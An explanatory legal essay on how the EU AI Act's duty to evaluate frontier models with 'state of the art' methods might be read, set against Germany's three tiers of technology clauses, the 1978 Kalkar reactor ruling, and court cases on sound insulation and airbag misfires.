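# The meaning of "state of the art" in technology safety law and in the EU AI Act's duty to evaluate models

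## What does a law ask for when it says "state of the art"?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires the companies behind the most capable AI models to evaluate those models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (Article 55(1)(a)). The Act does not define "state of the art", so companies and the officials who check their compliance must first work out how good the testing has to be. The phrase could mean the tests that most of the industry runs, the best test that anyone has shown to work, or whatever is necessary according to the latest research, whether or not a tool for it exists yet.

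Long before AI, legislators used phrases like "state of the art" in laws on buildings, gas pipes, factories and power stations, so that legal duties would keep up with engineering. German law is unusually explicit about what such phrases require. It separates three levels, each with its own fixed wording, and the Federal Constitutional Court set out their order in its 1978 ruling on the nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The AI Act has no such levels, so it is unclear which German level its phrase would match.

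### The companies, the models and the tests

The Act calls the company a "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for money or for free (definition reprinted in *COMPL-AI Framework*, 2024). The duty in Article 55 applies only to providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products (passages collected in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, 2026). The Act presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities", one of the grounds for the systemic-risk label, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Most people call these systems frontier models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) counts GPT-4, which OpenAI released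 in 2023, among them.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do or what effects it has, so that the tester can judge risk. If testers ask a model once to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software and it fails, they have not learned much. The same model may succeed if they give it the tools a programmer would have, let it try fifty times, or train it further on similar problems. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for this work of bringing out a model's full ability. A definition of "state of the art" would have to settle, among other things, how much elicitation a provider must do, since two teams that do different amounts can get opposite results from the same test on the same model.

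The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises the providers. It also buys outside expertise; the Commission mentions a call for tenders, one part of which covers evaluating AI agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf over many steps. The Act also tasked the Office with facilitating a Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, that turns the duties for frontier models into concrete measures. Signing the Code is voluntary, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that a provider may comply in another way.

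### Why legislators leave the phrase open

If a legislator writes the technical rules for safe installations into the statute, readers can find everything in one place, but the statute has to be amended whenever knowledge advances. *Technische Regeln im Spannungsfeld zwischen Selbstverwaltung und gesetzlichen Vorgaben* (2005), an article in a German gas and water industry journal, begins its comparison of drafting methods with this drawback. Germany's Justice Ministry gives the same warning in its handbook for legislative drafters, published in the federal gazette, the Bundesanzeiger (2024), and adds that specialist detail would overload the text.

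A law can also refer to a document that engineers have already written. A static reference names one dated version of the text. The handbook's example comes from the Sewage Sludge Ordinance, under which an authority may ask a testing body to show that it meets the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025 in the German edition of August 2005. This makes it clear which text applies. ISO, the international standards organisation, revised the standard in 2017, but a static reference still points to the old edition until somebody amends the ordinance.

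A dynamic reference points to rules or knowledge as they stand at any given time, so its content changes while the words of the law stay the same. Uhlmann, in *Private Normen und staatliches Recht*, reports a dispute about fees in the Swiss municipality of Zermatt. The fees depended on a standard of the Swiss engineers' and architects' association, and differed by 10% between its older and newer editions. The Federal Supreme Court treated the dispute as a question of static or dynamic reference, and explained that under a dynamic reference the rule can change without any action by the body that refers to it.

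German drafters worry about that feature when the rules belong to a private association, because an unelected body could then change what the law requires and parliament could neither foresee nor control its decisions. The Bundesanzeiger handbook therefore forbids such references in principle. It allows exceptions only where the state supervises the rulebook by statute (for instance, through a ministry's right of approval), the content is largely settled, and the reference has clear limits.

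The remaining method is to use an open phrase, which German lawyers call an indeterminate legal term. The legislator leaves it open on purpose, for authorities and courts to fill in case by case. The Prussian legal code of 1794 already obliged builders to follow the recognised rules of their craft, and put the duty in its chapter on crimes and punishments. According to *Technische Regeln im Spannungsfeld zwischen Selbstverwaltung und gesetzlichen Vorgaben*, open phrases are now by far the preferred method, but the people who have to obey the law can no longer tell from its text what it requires. The article also cites a count of about forty variants of the wording in German legislation. Lukes, a law professor at Münster, had complained about this variety a generation earlier in *Technischer Sachverstand und Rechtsentscheidung*. He thought open terms indispensable for technical matters, but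 he called the number of different ones superfluous and even harmful, since a reader cannot tell whether a new wording means a new level of requirement.

The word "dynamic" causes some confusion because it is used in two senses. German drafters keep it for references to a text "in the currently valid version" and treat open phrases as a separate method. Writers on the AI Act use it more broadly. The Future Society (2026), a policy institute, counts "best practices" and "state of the art" in the Code of Practice as dynamic references, because what they require changes with the field. The broader sense is more useful here, but it includes phrases like "state of the art" that, unlike a reference to a named rulebook, don't give a provider a document whose current edition it can look up.

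Someone still has to decide what the phrase requires in practice. Usually the practitioner decides first, since he must build something before any official has looked at it. Expert committees come next. Private associations write most of the rules at the lowest German level. At the higher levels, the rules come mainly from committees under public law, whose members are drawn from government, industry, science and the accident insurers, or from the authorities themselves. Authorities must also interpret the phrase when they grant a licence or inspect a plant, and courts must do so when somebody sues. Lukes describes this as a transfer of power, in which a parliament that writes only a broad requirement leaves the actual decision to others, from judges to the interested parties.

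Legislators have reduced the uncertainty of the open phrase, while keeping it, by attaching a presumption. German energy law requires operators of gas installations to observe the generally recognised rules of technology, and it presumes that they have done so if they followed the rulebook of the gas and water association, the DVGW. An operator may use another method, but must prove in a dispute that it is also generally recognised. This gives the association a good deal of influence. In a variant that reduces this influence, a committee works out the rules and a ministry publishes them before the presumption applies. The AI Act's Code of Practice serves a related purpose. It is not binding, but providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until technical standards exist, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains.

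### Three questions about a boiler

A hot-water boiler in a block of flats will burst if its pressure climbs too high, and the law requires the owner to guard against that. How much the owner has to do depends on the standard the law sets.

A law may require only what competent builders already do. For example, they fit a valve that opens at a set pressure, and they have done so for so long that nobody in the trade doubts that it works. Such a law demands the generally recognised rules of technology (*allgemein anerkannte Regeln der Technik*), meaning methods that most practitioners accept and that are proven in use.

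A law may instead require the state of technology (*Stand der Technik*), meaning what the best proven design can do. Suppose two manufacturers sell a boiler with an extra sensor that cuts the burner before the valve has to open. Most builders have never installed one, but it has run without trouble in trial buildings, and leading engineers are confident that it works. The law then requires this boiler or one as good, even if everyone else on the street has only a valve.

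Now suppose the law requires the precautions that science shows are needed. Materials researchers have published good evidence that a common boiler steel develops hairline cracks after years of heating and cooling, and that only constant monitoring of the metal would catch them in time. No company makes such a monitor. Under the standard of the state of science and technology (*Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik*), the owner must keep the boiler off until someone has built one.

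German drafters choose among the three standards according to how dangerous the thing is and how well engineers can control it. They keep the highest, the state of science and technology, for very great hazards such as nuclear power, not for a basement boiler. The lower two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Halstenberg (2025), in *Weg von den allgemein anerkannten Regeln der Technik hin zu ingenieurmäßigen Lösungen*, argues that German builders already work largely to the state of technology because of other legal requirements, and that courts often accept a current rulebook as proof of what the trade recognises. If he is right, the valve and the sensor may have to meet the same standard, whichever one the statute uses.

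With frontier models, even the question about competent builders is hard to answer. Boiler makers have a long record of which valves opened and which did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sees a trend towards more standardised evaluation, and counts the EU's Code as part of it, but finds that evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world "remains limited". A method can therefore be common among developers without having proved itself in practice as the valve has.

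### A trap in translation

English translators usually render *Stand der Technik* as "state of the art". An English reader then thinks of the newest and best thing there is, and places the phrase at the top of the scale. In German law it belongs in the middle, with the state of science and technology above it. "State of technology" is the more literal rendering, and it keeps the German tier apart from the "state of the art" of EU law, whose level is the very thing in question. (Patent lawyers use *Stand der Technik* in an unrelated sense, for the prior art against which an examiner measures an invention, and the EPO's *Kapitel IV*, a chapter of the European Patent Office's guidelines, has it as its title.)

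The EU's phrase may not mean the German middle tier, even though "state of the art" is that tier's usual English name. According to the Justice Ministry's handbook, EU law often calls the middle tier "the best available techniques". The Commission also supplied its own definition of state of the art when it asked the European standards bodies to write standards on AI. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes it as a developed stage of technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and "is accepted as good practice in technology". State of the art in this sense need not include research that is still experimental. In the boiler example, that sounds closer to the valve than to the sensor. The Code of Practice, written for providers of frontier models, defines the same phrase as the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology",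 which would not describe the valve.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), which examined a draft of the Commission's request, found the definition vague "to the point of being circular". It was unclear whether standards have to follow the state of the art or determine it. The Act as passed has not resolved this. *Standard Setting*, a guide to the law from artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that the experts who write the standards are expected to supply the detail and update it when the state of the art changes. But under Article 55 the standardised protocols must reflect the state of the art, so a state of the art has to exist before the experts start writing.

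The Code's term "forefront" does not solve this problem either. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to determine which measures qualify, or when new evidence should raise the standard. If two providers test for the same danger in different ways and each claims that its method is the forefront, neither text contains a procedure for deciding between them.

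## What did the Kalkar ruling say about the three tiers?

The German tiers got their fixed order from a lawsuit over a nuclear power station at Kalkar, on the lower Rhine. On 18 December 1972 two ministers of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia jointly granted a company in Essen the first partial permit to build the SNR-300, a fast breeder reactor, which makes new nuclear fuel while it runs. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *快滋生反應器核電廠案* (1978), a complete Chinese translation of the decision from Taiwan's Constitutional Court, a mixture of uranium and plutonium would split in the core, while uranium-238 in a surrounding zone turned into more plutonium. Liquid sodium would carry off the heat to raise steam for a 300-megawatt turbine.

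A farmer who lived a kilometre from the site sued in February 1973 to have the permit revoked. The administrative court in Düsseldorf dismissed his claim that October. He appealed, and the higher administrative court in Münster came to doubt that the statute behind the permit was constitutional. On 18 August 1977 it suspended the appeal and referred the matter to the Federal Constitutional Court, as the German constitution (the Basic Law) requires when a court considers a statute unconstitutional.

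The Münster judges were mainly worried about the consequences of breeder reactors. Somebody has to obtain, reprocess, transport and store the plutonium, and plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,390 years. The judges thought the controls in the Atomic Energy Act would leave officials reacting to developments that parliament no longer governed. The abstract of their decision, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, cites the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law as grounds.

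The referral put the breeder programme in doubt when, by the operator's account, about 1.2 billion marks had already been spent on the Kalkar plant. In answers to members of parliament, printed in the Bundestag's *Drucksache 8/1940*, the federal government said it was considering an amendment to remove the legal uncertainty. The amendment would have allowed breeders only as demonstration or prototype plants.

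### The two questions

The Constitutional Court first had to decide whether parliament itself must vote on breeder reactors, because German constitutional law reserves to the legislature the decisions that matter most for basic rights. In *Kalkar Case 1*, an abridged English translation (Kommers, 1997), the judges agreed with the Münster court that only parliament can decide whether the country may use nuclear energy at all. But they held that parliament had already done so by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which they read as covering breeders. Parliament did not also have to declare that it accepted the risks of this particular type.

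The judges gave weight to the fact that Kalkar was a prototype. Parliament would decide about breeders on an industrial scale in the 1990s at the earliest, and it might have to look at its original decision again if unforeseen developments undermined it. Until then the assessment was political, and the court had no legal criteria with which to replace it. (The decision on industrial use never came. Protest, money problems and a changed party landscape ended the project, and the finished reactor never went into operation.)

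The Münster court's other complaint was that the licensing clause was too vague. Under section 7(2) no. 3 of the Atomic Energy Act, an authority may license a nuclear plant only if the applicant has taken the precautions against damage that are necessary according to the state of science and technology. The farmer argued that the clause did not settle whether necessity depended on the probability of an accident or on its consequences, and so left officials to weigh electricity against lives. He said an accident at Kalkar could cause more than 40,000 cases of lung cancer from inhaled plutonium alone.

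In defence of the clause, the state government argued that its wording was the same for every type of reactor, so it could hardly be definite enough for an ordinary reactor and too indefinite for a breeder. The federal government added that parliament lacked the expertise to write every reactor safety requirement into a statute, and that its procedures were too slow to keep such a statute up to date.

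The court held that the clause was definite enough. How much precision a statute needs depends on its subject and on how deeply the rules intrude on people's lives, and lawyers had long worked with open terms such as "reliability", which appears in the same section. To explain why an open term was right for technical safety, the judges compared the clause with two others that parliament might have used. Lawyers now cite this comparison for the three tiers. It takes up little more than a page, at about page 135, of a decision that runs from page 89 to page 147 in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Volume 49*.

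### What an authority has to find out

The court said that under all three phrases, authorities and courts have to make up for the "regulatory deficit" (Kommers's translation) left by the legislator. This is harder under some phrases than others.

When a statute refers to the generally recognised rules of technology, an authority only has to find out what most practitioners think. It can ask experts from the trade or look at the trade's rulebooks, and does not have to judge whether the majority is right. A firm can do the same before it builds anything, so it knows fairly well what the law requires. In the court's view, the drawback is that the law always lags behind technical development, because a better method has no legal force until most of the trade accepts it.

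The state of technology removes most of that lag by moving the legal standard to the front of technical development. Kommers translates this tier as "state of the art", which "does not require general recognition and practical confirmation". In the slightly weaker German wording, recognition and proven use are not decisive on their own. An engineer can still cite them as evidence that a method works, but cannot rule out a better method by pointing out that few firms have adopted it.

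Under the "state of the art" standard, officials can no longer simply rely on the majority view among practitioners. They have to enter the disputes among engineers and work out what is technically necessary, suitable, appropriate and avoidable. The court acknowledged that this makes the facts harder to establish and assess. Two competent authorities could do this conscientiously and reach different results, and a firm that wants to know its duty in advance has to predict how a dispute among specialists will be resolved.

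The licensing clause for reactors goes further by adding science to the standard. The court said the legislator uses this wording to put even stronger pressure on the law to keep up with scientific and technical development. The authority has to establish which precautions are necessary according to the latest scientific findings. The court did not separately address the resulting loss of legal certainty, but it must be greater than at the middle tier, because scientists who disagree about how a reactor core would behave in an accident that has never happened can't observe it the way engineers can watch a device run. They have only calculations and small experiments to argue over, and their findings may change between the application and the permit.

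The court's paragraph does not mention cost at the lowest tier, although later accounts do. *Technische Regeln im Spannungsfeld zwischen Selbstverwaltung und gesetzlichen Vorgaben* treats cost as part of the definition of recognised rules, gives it less weight at the middle tier, and excludes it at the highest tier where the aim is to avert danger. The article attributes to the Kalkar judgment an instruction that rule-makers should consider cost when they write recognised rules. Proportionality, a general principle of German public law, is a better basis for that instruction than the passage on the tiers.

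### When nobody can build the necessary precaution

At the two lower tiers, the duty cannot exceed what engineers can do, because most of the trade cannot have accepted a device that does not exist, and a method whose suitability is assured must at least have worked somewhere. The third tier has no such limit. The court said that if the latest scientific findings show that a precaution is necessary and nobody can yet build it, the authority may not grant the licence.

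In an invented example, researchers publish good evidence that a small sodium leak could within seconds become a fire that breaches the reactor vessel, and that only a sensor many times faster than any on the market would allow a safe shutdown. The company, like the owner of the boiler with the cracking steel, could not start its plant until somebody built such a sensor or found a design that does not need one.

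The rule makes sense because the authority starts from the harm under the Atomic Energy Act and asks what would prevent it, whereas at the lower tiers it starts from the available methods and asks whether the applicant has used one that is good enough. If engineers do not know how to prevent the harm, the applicant bears the consequence, because the law does not assume that every plant somebody wants to build must be possible. This strictness has been qualified. *Rechtliche Anforderungen an die technische Sicherheit von Kernanlagen* (Nolte 1984), a dissertation on this one clause, discusses the limit of technical feasibility under the heading of principle and exception.

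### Why the court accepted an open clause

The court preferred an open clause to detailed rules, even for something as dangerous as plutonium. Detailed rules would have let people read in the statute how well the state protects them, but the judges reasoned that the Basic Law protects life and health, and that a reactor threatens both for as long as it runs. If parliament had written the best safety measures of 1959 into the Act, citizens would have had 1959 protection in 1978, however much engineers had learned in between. Under an open clause, protection improves as knowledge does, without a vote in parliament. The court called this dynamic protection of basic rights.

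Fixed rules would also have given engineers no legal reason to do better than the statute required. In Kommers's translation, the court said rigid rules would be "regression at the expense of safety". Fritz Ossenbühl, a law professor who wrote an opinion for the plant operator's side, had similarly argued that a legislator who wants safety requirements to follow technical progress cannot write them as fixed rules.

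The court admitted that open clauses reduce legal certainty somewhat, but said that people have to tolerate this at least where parliament would otherwise have to pass impractical rules or none at all. This reasoning supports open clauses where knowledge moves quickly and the danger is serious, but it does not justify vague statutes in general. The judges thought the executive better equipped than parliament to assess the risks of a nuclear plant and keep adjusting the safety measures, but they assumed that the licensing authority would read the science and could refuse a permit. If an authority only checks whether the applicant has filed the right papers, an open clause gives less protection than a detailed one, because neither the statute nor the official sets a real requirement.

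### Practical reason and residual risk

Taken literally, a duty to take every necessary precaution would prevent anyone from running a reactor, because scientists can always describe another chain of failures and no precaution covers them all. The Federal Constitutional Court addressed this problem in the decision's sixth headnote. It said that requiring rules to exclude every danger with absolute certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and might rule out every licence for the use of technology. For the ordering of society, the court said, estimates based on practical reason have to be enough.

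The court required that, according to the state of science and technology, it appear practically excluded that the damage will occur. The uncertainty that remains is the residual risk, which the court regarded as inescapable and therefore as a burden that all citizens must bear as part of living in society. The court said that the Act does not accept residual damage, but that it allows a licence even though nobody can rule out future damage with absolute certainty.

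The court thought certainty was unattainable because predictions of damage are always approximate. In a passage Halstenberg quotes, the court reasoned that a legislator estimates future damage from how often similar things have happened before, and has to rely on simulated events where there is too little experience. Even when such knowledge has become a scientific law, any new experience can correct it. Halstenberg uses the passage to explain the tiers, with recognised rules resting on experience and the state of technology more on simulation, but the court used it to show why no legislator can promise complete safety at any tier.

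The court also answered the farmer's question about probability and consequences by considering the two together. It required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower still the more serious the possible harm. The same small chance of failure could therefore be acceptable in a factory boiler and unacceptable in a reactor that could make a region uninhabitable. In *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, a lecture on risk as a legal problem, Marburger (1981) likewise describes the size of a technical risk as depending on both the probability of damage and its likely extent.

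The judges gave no figure for how improbable an accident must be before practical reason may disregard it, and they left the executive to determine which risks are acceptable. The Federal Administrative Court built on this in its 1985 ruling on the Wyhl reactor. According to a claimants' brief published by the physicians' organisation IPPNW, the court held that judges may not replace the executive's assessment of scientific disputes with their own.

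An applicant cannot avoid the rule about precautions that nobody can build by calling the danger a residual risk. The authority first asks whether, on the latest findings, the harm is practically excluded without the precaution. If it is, the precaution is not necessary and everyone must bear the remaining uncertainty. If it is not, the precaution is necessary, and the danger does not become a residual risk just because no company makes the precaution. In the invented case of the sodium leak, the researchers' good evidence means the fire is not practically excluded, so the precaution is necessary. If they had merely been unable to prove that such a fire is impossible, the authority could have granted the licence.

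The line also moves over time. The environment ministry (BMUV) cites Kalkar in *Constitution and Laws* for the state's duty to "undertake every effort to identify potential hazards at an early stage". A risk that was residual when the authority issued the permit may stop being residual when a new finding is published, and the authority will miss the change if it no longer looks for new findings.

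### Breuer's article and Marburger's book

The three-tier scheme is older than the 1978 Kalkar decision. Rüdiger Breuer, a specialist in public law, had already ranked the technology clauses by strictness in a 1976 article in *Archiv des öffentlichen Rechts* on how the legal system incorporates technical rules. The judges adopted an ordering from the literature and lent it their authority. Practitioners usually credit the scheme to the court. Halstenberg traces it essentially to the decision, and the 2005 article in the gas and water journal reports that the Constitutional Court set up the "three-step theory", which has since largely prevailed.

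Peter Marburger's book on the rules of technology in law came out in 1979, a year after the decision, so the judges cannot have used it as a source. It covered the subject at length and quickly became a standard reference. Lukes cited it two years later for its account of the standards that private associations write.

The court needed only the highest tier to decide the case, which affects how much weight the three-tier scheme carries. Parliament had used the words "state of science and technology", and the judges described the two lower tiers to show what it had chosen not to use. They applied neither of them to any facts and had no occasion to test the boundary between them. The passage is also short, which helps explain why it has been so easy to quote and why courts and writers have had trouble with the boundary ever since.

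### Do the tiers stay apart?

The main criticism, which Halstenberg makes about building law, is that the lower two tiers merge in practice. He argues that a recognised rule needs years of proven use, but standards bodies now revise their technical standards so often that a rule rarely stays unchanged long enough to be proven. They do this partly because new energy-saving laws keep changing the requirements. The principles of DIN, the German standards institute, require its standards to reflect the state of technology, in the hope that they will become generally recognised later.

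No list shows which rulebooks are generally recognised, so German judges use two shortcuts. Many leave the question to the expert witness, although it is a question of law. Others accept a current rulebook as proof of general recognition, a practice for which Halstenberg finds no basis in the code of civil procedure. As a result, judges often apply the "state of technology" standard, which the legislator had wanted to avoid.

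Völkel makes a more radical version of the criticism in a study at the University of Vienna. He re-examines whether the three-step theory holds for Austrian law and proposes a new understanding of technology clauses. In his account, the starting point is the conduct that a clause makes correct, and a court then works out the technical content for each case.

The best reply to the critics is that the tiers still determine who has to prove what, even when they require the same technology. At the lowest tier, a firm that follows an accepted rulebook can usually rely on it, as gas operators can on the DVGW's, and anyone who says the rulebook is out of date has to prove it. At the middle tier, the firm has less protection, because agreement within its trade is no longer decisive and an opponent can point to a more advanced method that demonstrably works. At the highest tier, section 7 of the Atomic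 Energy Act allows the authority to issue a licence only if the necessary precautions are in place, so it must refuse one if serious doubt about them remains after all the evidence is in.

Halstenberg's own material supports the reply. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a German builder owes the customer work that follows the recognised rules. If he uses a more advanced method that has not yet proved itself, the work counts as defective even if nothing has cracked or leaked, because the customer bears a higher risk that something will. This rule would make no sense if the two tiers were the same. Halstenberg stresses that the rule also leads builders to keep to the old methods, so new ones seldom get the years of use that would make them generally recognised.

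## How do German statutes and courts tell the tiers apart in practice?

Besides knowing which tier is stricter, a judge deciding a case has to know whose opinion counts, how long a method must have been in use and whether the defendant can cite cost as a defence. Parliament has defined the middle tier by statute. For the other two, judges and officials rely on the Justice Ministry's drafting handbook and more than a century of case law.

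### The written definitions

The best-known definition of "state of technology" is in section 3(6) of the Federal Immission Control Act, the main German law on pollution from industrial plants. The Act defines it as the stage of development of advanced processes, equipment or ways of running a plant at which the practical suitability of a measure to limit emissions, keep the plant safe or otherwise protect the environment "appears assured". *Stand der Technik nach §3 Abs. 6 BImSchG* (2019), an information sheet from Bavaria's environment agency (Bayerisches Landesamt für Umwelt), prints the definition in full.

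The word "advanced" means that the average plant does not set the standard, and "practical suitability" excludes a method that has only worked in a laboratory. But suitability only has to *appear* assured, so engineers can rely on a well-founded forecast without waiting until hundreds of plants have run the method for years.

The Act requires operators who need a permit to take precautions against harmful effects on the environment, in particular through measures that match the state of technology as defined there (summarised in Umweltbundesamt's *Ausgestaltung der Betreiberpflichten des Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetzes im Hinblick auf energieeffizienzbezogene Maßnahmen zur Luftreinhaltung*, 2018). Because this is a duty of precaution, an operator can't justify keeping an old filter by showing that nobody downwind has fallen ill.

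An annex to the Act lists criteria for determining the state of technology. According to Bayerisches Landesamt für Umwelt's *Kriterien zur Bestimmung des Standes der Technik* (2019), they include low-waste technology, less dangerous substances and comparable methods. Before applying these, officials must consider whether the effort a measure takes is in proportion to its benefit. They must judge this for "installations of a given kind", so one company's finances do not settle it. For example, if a filter would halve the dust from a foundry and most foundries of that size could pay for it, a foundry close to bankruptcy cannot argue that the filter goes beyond the state of technology. The particular plant matters later, when the authority considers ordering an upgrade and must take account of the plant's remaining life and technical peculiarities.

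In 2015 a company asked the Federal Administrative Court whether officials may consider an individual firm's conduct when they weigh effort against benefit. The judges said the company's argument missed the point, and its complaint failed (decision reproduced in the legal database Omnilex, 2015). The wording of the annex therefore remains the best guide.

The Federal Water Act has nearly the same list. Its annex, in gesetze.legal's *Anlage 1 WHG* (2009), includes the same balance of effort and benefit and refers to comparable methods that operators have successfully tried in operation. This helps show that successful use at one or a few plants can be enough proof for the middle tier, even if the rest of the industry has never used the method.

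The Hazardous Substances Ordinance uses the same core wording as the Immission Control Act but applies it to the health and safety of people who work with dangerous chemicals. It also refers to comparable methods that have succeeded in practice. Unlike the two environmental statutes, it does not add a weighing of costs and benefits to the definition. An employer can still appeal to the general principle of proportionality, but has no list of criteria to cite. TRGS 460, a technical rule under the Ordinance, helps employers determine the state of the art. *Analytische Betrachtung des unbestimmten Rechtsbegriffs 'Stand der Technik'* (Knust, 2021) covers this rule in a study of the term in occupational, fire and environmental protection.

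According to the Justice Ministry's handbook, generally recognised rules depend on the opinion of users, consumers and public bodies as well as specialists. A method need not have proved itself yet if these groups expect it to do so in the foreseeable future. For the state of technology, the prevailing opinion of *leading* specialists counts, and the method should, if possible, have been used successfully in operation. For the highest tier, the opinion of leading specialists in both science and engineering counts.

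### Which statutes use which tier

The lowest tier, the generally recognised rules, governs ordinary technical work. Section 49 of the Energy Industry Act applies it to power lines and gas pipes. Under the Criminal Code, someone who breaks these rules on a building site and endangers another person's life or health commits an offence, which the DVGW traces to an old Prussian provision against careless builders. In 1910 the Imperial Court, then the highest German criminal court, gave the phrase its classic reading. Science had to show that a rule was correct, and the technicians who did the work had to know the rule and accept it as right.

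The Water Act uses two tiers. A factory that discharges waste water into a river has to keep pollution as low as the state of technology allows. In other respects, those who build and operate sewage plants only have to follow the generally recognised rules. The trade already knows how to build a concrete tank, but the legislator wants water treatment to improve as methods do.

Few German statutes use the highest tier, the "state of science and technology". It appears in the licensing clause of the Atomic Energy Act and in the Genetic Engineering Act's rules on laboratories and the release of modified organisms. Product liability law also uses the phrase, but courts give it a somewhat different effect there.

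The definitions and the Kalkar passage together give four tests that apply to any phrase of this kind, whatever its wording.

| Test | Generally recognised rules of technology | State of technology | State of science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose acceptance counts? | Most practitioners in the field | Leading specialists; the habits of the majority do not decide | Leading scientists and engineers, on the latest findings |
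| How much proof in use? | General use that has proved the method | Assured practical suitability; successful trials in operation can be enough | None is needed to show that a precaution is necessary |
| Does cost count? | Yes, mainly when the trade writes its rules | Yes, against the benefit, for installations of that kind | Not where the aim is to avert danger |
| What if the measure cannot be achieved? | The duty does not go beyond what the trade already does | The duty ends where suitable methods end, but a new plant that falls short of them gets no permit | No licence until somebody can build it |

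In *Der Stand der Technik im Schweizer Umweltrecht und die beste verfügbare Technik*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment office, Heselhaus (2023) ranks technology clauses by how widespread they require a technique to be. The order is sensible, but an official can't tell from a technique's spread whether to consider cost, or what to do when nobody has the technique.

### The presumption that a rulebook is right

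Section 49 of the Energy Industry Act creates the presumption in favour of the DVGW's rulebook and gives the electrical engineers' association VDE's rulebook the same effect for electrical installations. Building law has no such general clause for DIN standards, but courts and lawyers reason in much the same way. According to Umwelt-Campus' *Stand der Technik*, a contractor who builds to the written standards is presumed to have met the recognised rules. It describes such standards as expert opinions given in advance.

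The presumption rests on how the associations write their rules. Experts sit on their committees, and the public can object to a draft before it becomes final. If nobody in the trade has raised a serious objection, a court has some reason to think that the trade accepts the rule. The DVGW regards this objection procedure as a core element of generally recognised rules and criticises state-run committees for almost entirely lacking it, though its own rulebook benefits from the comparison.

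The other side can rebut the presumption that a standard reflects the recognised rules. Locher-Weiss (2025), a construction lawyer, points out that a standard may be out of date, so that the trade now does better work than it requires, or ahead of the trade, so that it requires more than the recognised rules do. A customer would usually rebut the presumption by calling an expert witness to show what competent firms were building at the time, for example from comparable projects, manufacturers' instructions or stricter guidelines that the trade had adopted. Showing that a better method exists somewhere is not enough, since that is a middle-tier argument.

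The contractor carries some of the risk when DIN standards lag behind practice. According to the Umwelt-Campus text, he may not rely on the current DIN text alone and must also master techniques that have already become generally established.

### A wall that met the standard and still fell short

The Federal Court of Justice dealt with an out-of-date standard on 14 May 1998, in a dispute about sound insulation in a new building (VII ZR 184/97). The standard, DIN 4109, sets minimum values for how much sound the parts of a building must block. Builders in such cases argue that their work is free of defects because it meets those values.

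The court did not accept that this settles the matter. It held that DIN standards are private technical recommendations, not legal rules, and that they may reflect the recognised rules of technology or lag behind them. A customer can expect a new home to offer the quality and comfort of comparable buildings that other firms finish at the same time, and the builder tacitly promises this when he signs the contract. The relevant date is when the customer accepts the work, which may be years after the architect looked up the standard.

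The judges added that if the agreed construction, properly carried out, stops more sound than DIN 4109 requires, the builder owes the higher value. *90 Jahre Schallschutz* (Nocke, Schneider and Burkhart, 2025) gives the standard's minimum for a wall between two flats as 53 decibels. If the contract describes a wall that would reach 57 decibels with proper workmanship, and sloppy joints bring it down to 53, the wall is defective even though it meets the standard. Because the decibel scale is logarithmic, the wall lets through about two and a half times as much sound energy as it should.

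The court went further in later rulings. According to the Bundestag's research service, it said in 2007 that the stricter levels II and III of a guideline from the engineers' association VDI, or a supplement to DIN 4109 with higher values, could help show what a builder owes. Vogel and Kornadt, in *Sound insulation in residential building*, quote a ruling that the values of DIN 4109 were unfit "from the outset" to count as recognised rules, in principle even where the contract refers to the standard. This is because the standard's minimum values protect residents from unreasonable disturbance, while people who buy a modern flat expect more quiet than that.

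Nocke and his co-authors find that these minimum requirements have hardly changed for decades, and they consider the 2018 edition legally doubtful for housing. Building authorities still enforce it, so a builder has to satisfy both the official minimum and a higher contractual level. A new draft of the requirements, DIN's *Schallschutz im Hochbau* (2026), appeared on 14 August 2026. If the final version contains stricter values, publication alone will not make them recognised rules, because under the 1998 ruling that depends on what the trade accepts and builds.

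The lowest tier measures a builder's work against general practice. In this case practice was ahead of the written rule, which helped the customer. If the whole industry skimped in the same way, this tier would give him very little protection. Courts dealing with dangerous products have therefore refused to treat industry practice as decisive.

### The airbag that fired by itself

On 24 April 2003 both side airbags on the driver's side of a BMW 330d went off without a crash. The driver said he had hit a pothole or swerved onto an unpaved verge, that the airbags had injured his carotid artery, and that he later had a stroke. He sued the manufacturer. The appeal court in Jena dismissed his claim because the state of technology offered no way to prevent the misfire. Extra sensors were possible, but elaborate and expensive.

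The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) overturned that decision in *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009). It held that a manufacturer must take the safety measures that are possible in design under the latest state of science and technology at the time of sale. Courts may not equate that level with what is usual in the industry, because an industry's precautions can lag behind technical development. The judges also found a contradiction in the Jena court's reasoning. An expert had said that ultrasonic sensors around the car could check whether anything had touched it before the airbags fired. If that was technically possible, it could not be beyond the state of science and technology. The judges suspected that the Jena court had mistaken industry custom for the legal standard.

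Although the court used the vocabulary of the third and highest tier, the design it required of the manufacturer is closer to the middle tier. A safer alternative counts only if it is ready for series production, which excludes ideas from the drawing board and designs still in testing. The measure must also be reasonable. The court considered production costs, consumer habits, sales prospects and the ratio of cost to benefit, but demanded more where life and health are at stake.

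Liability law keeps some of the third tier's strictness when nobody can avoid a product's danger. The court must then weigh the kind and extent of the risk, its probability and the product's benefits to decide whether the manufacturer may sell the product at all. A useful product may pass, usually with a duty to warn the buyer, whereas in nuclear licensing, the permit must be refused if no one can build a necessary precaution.

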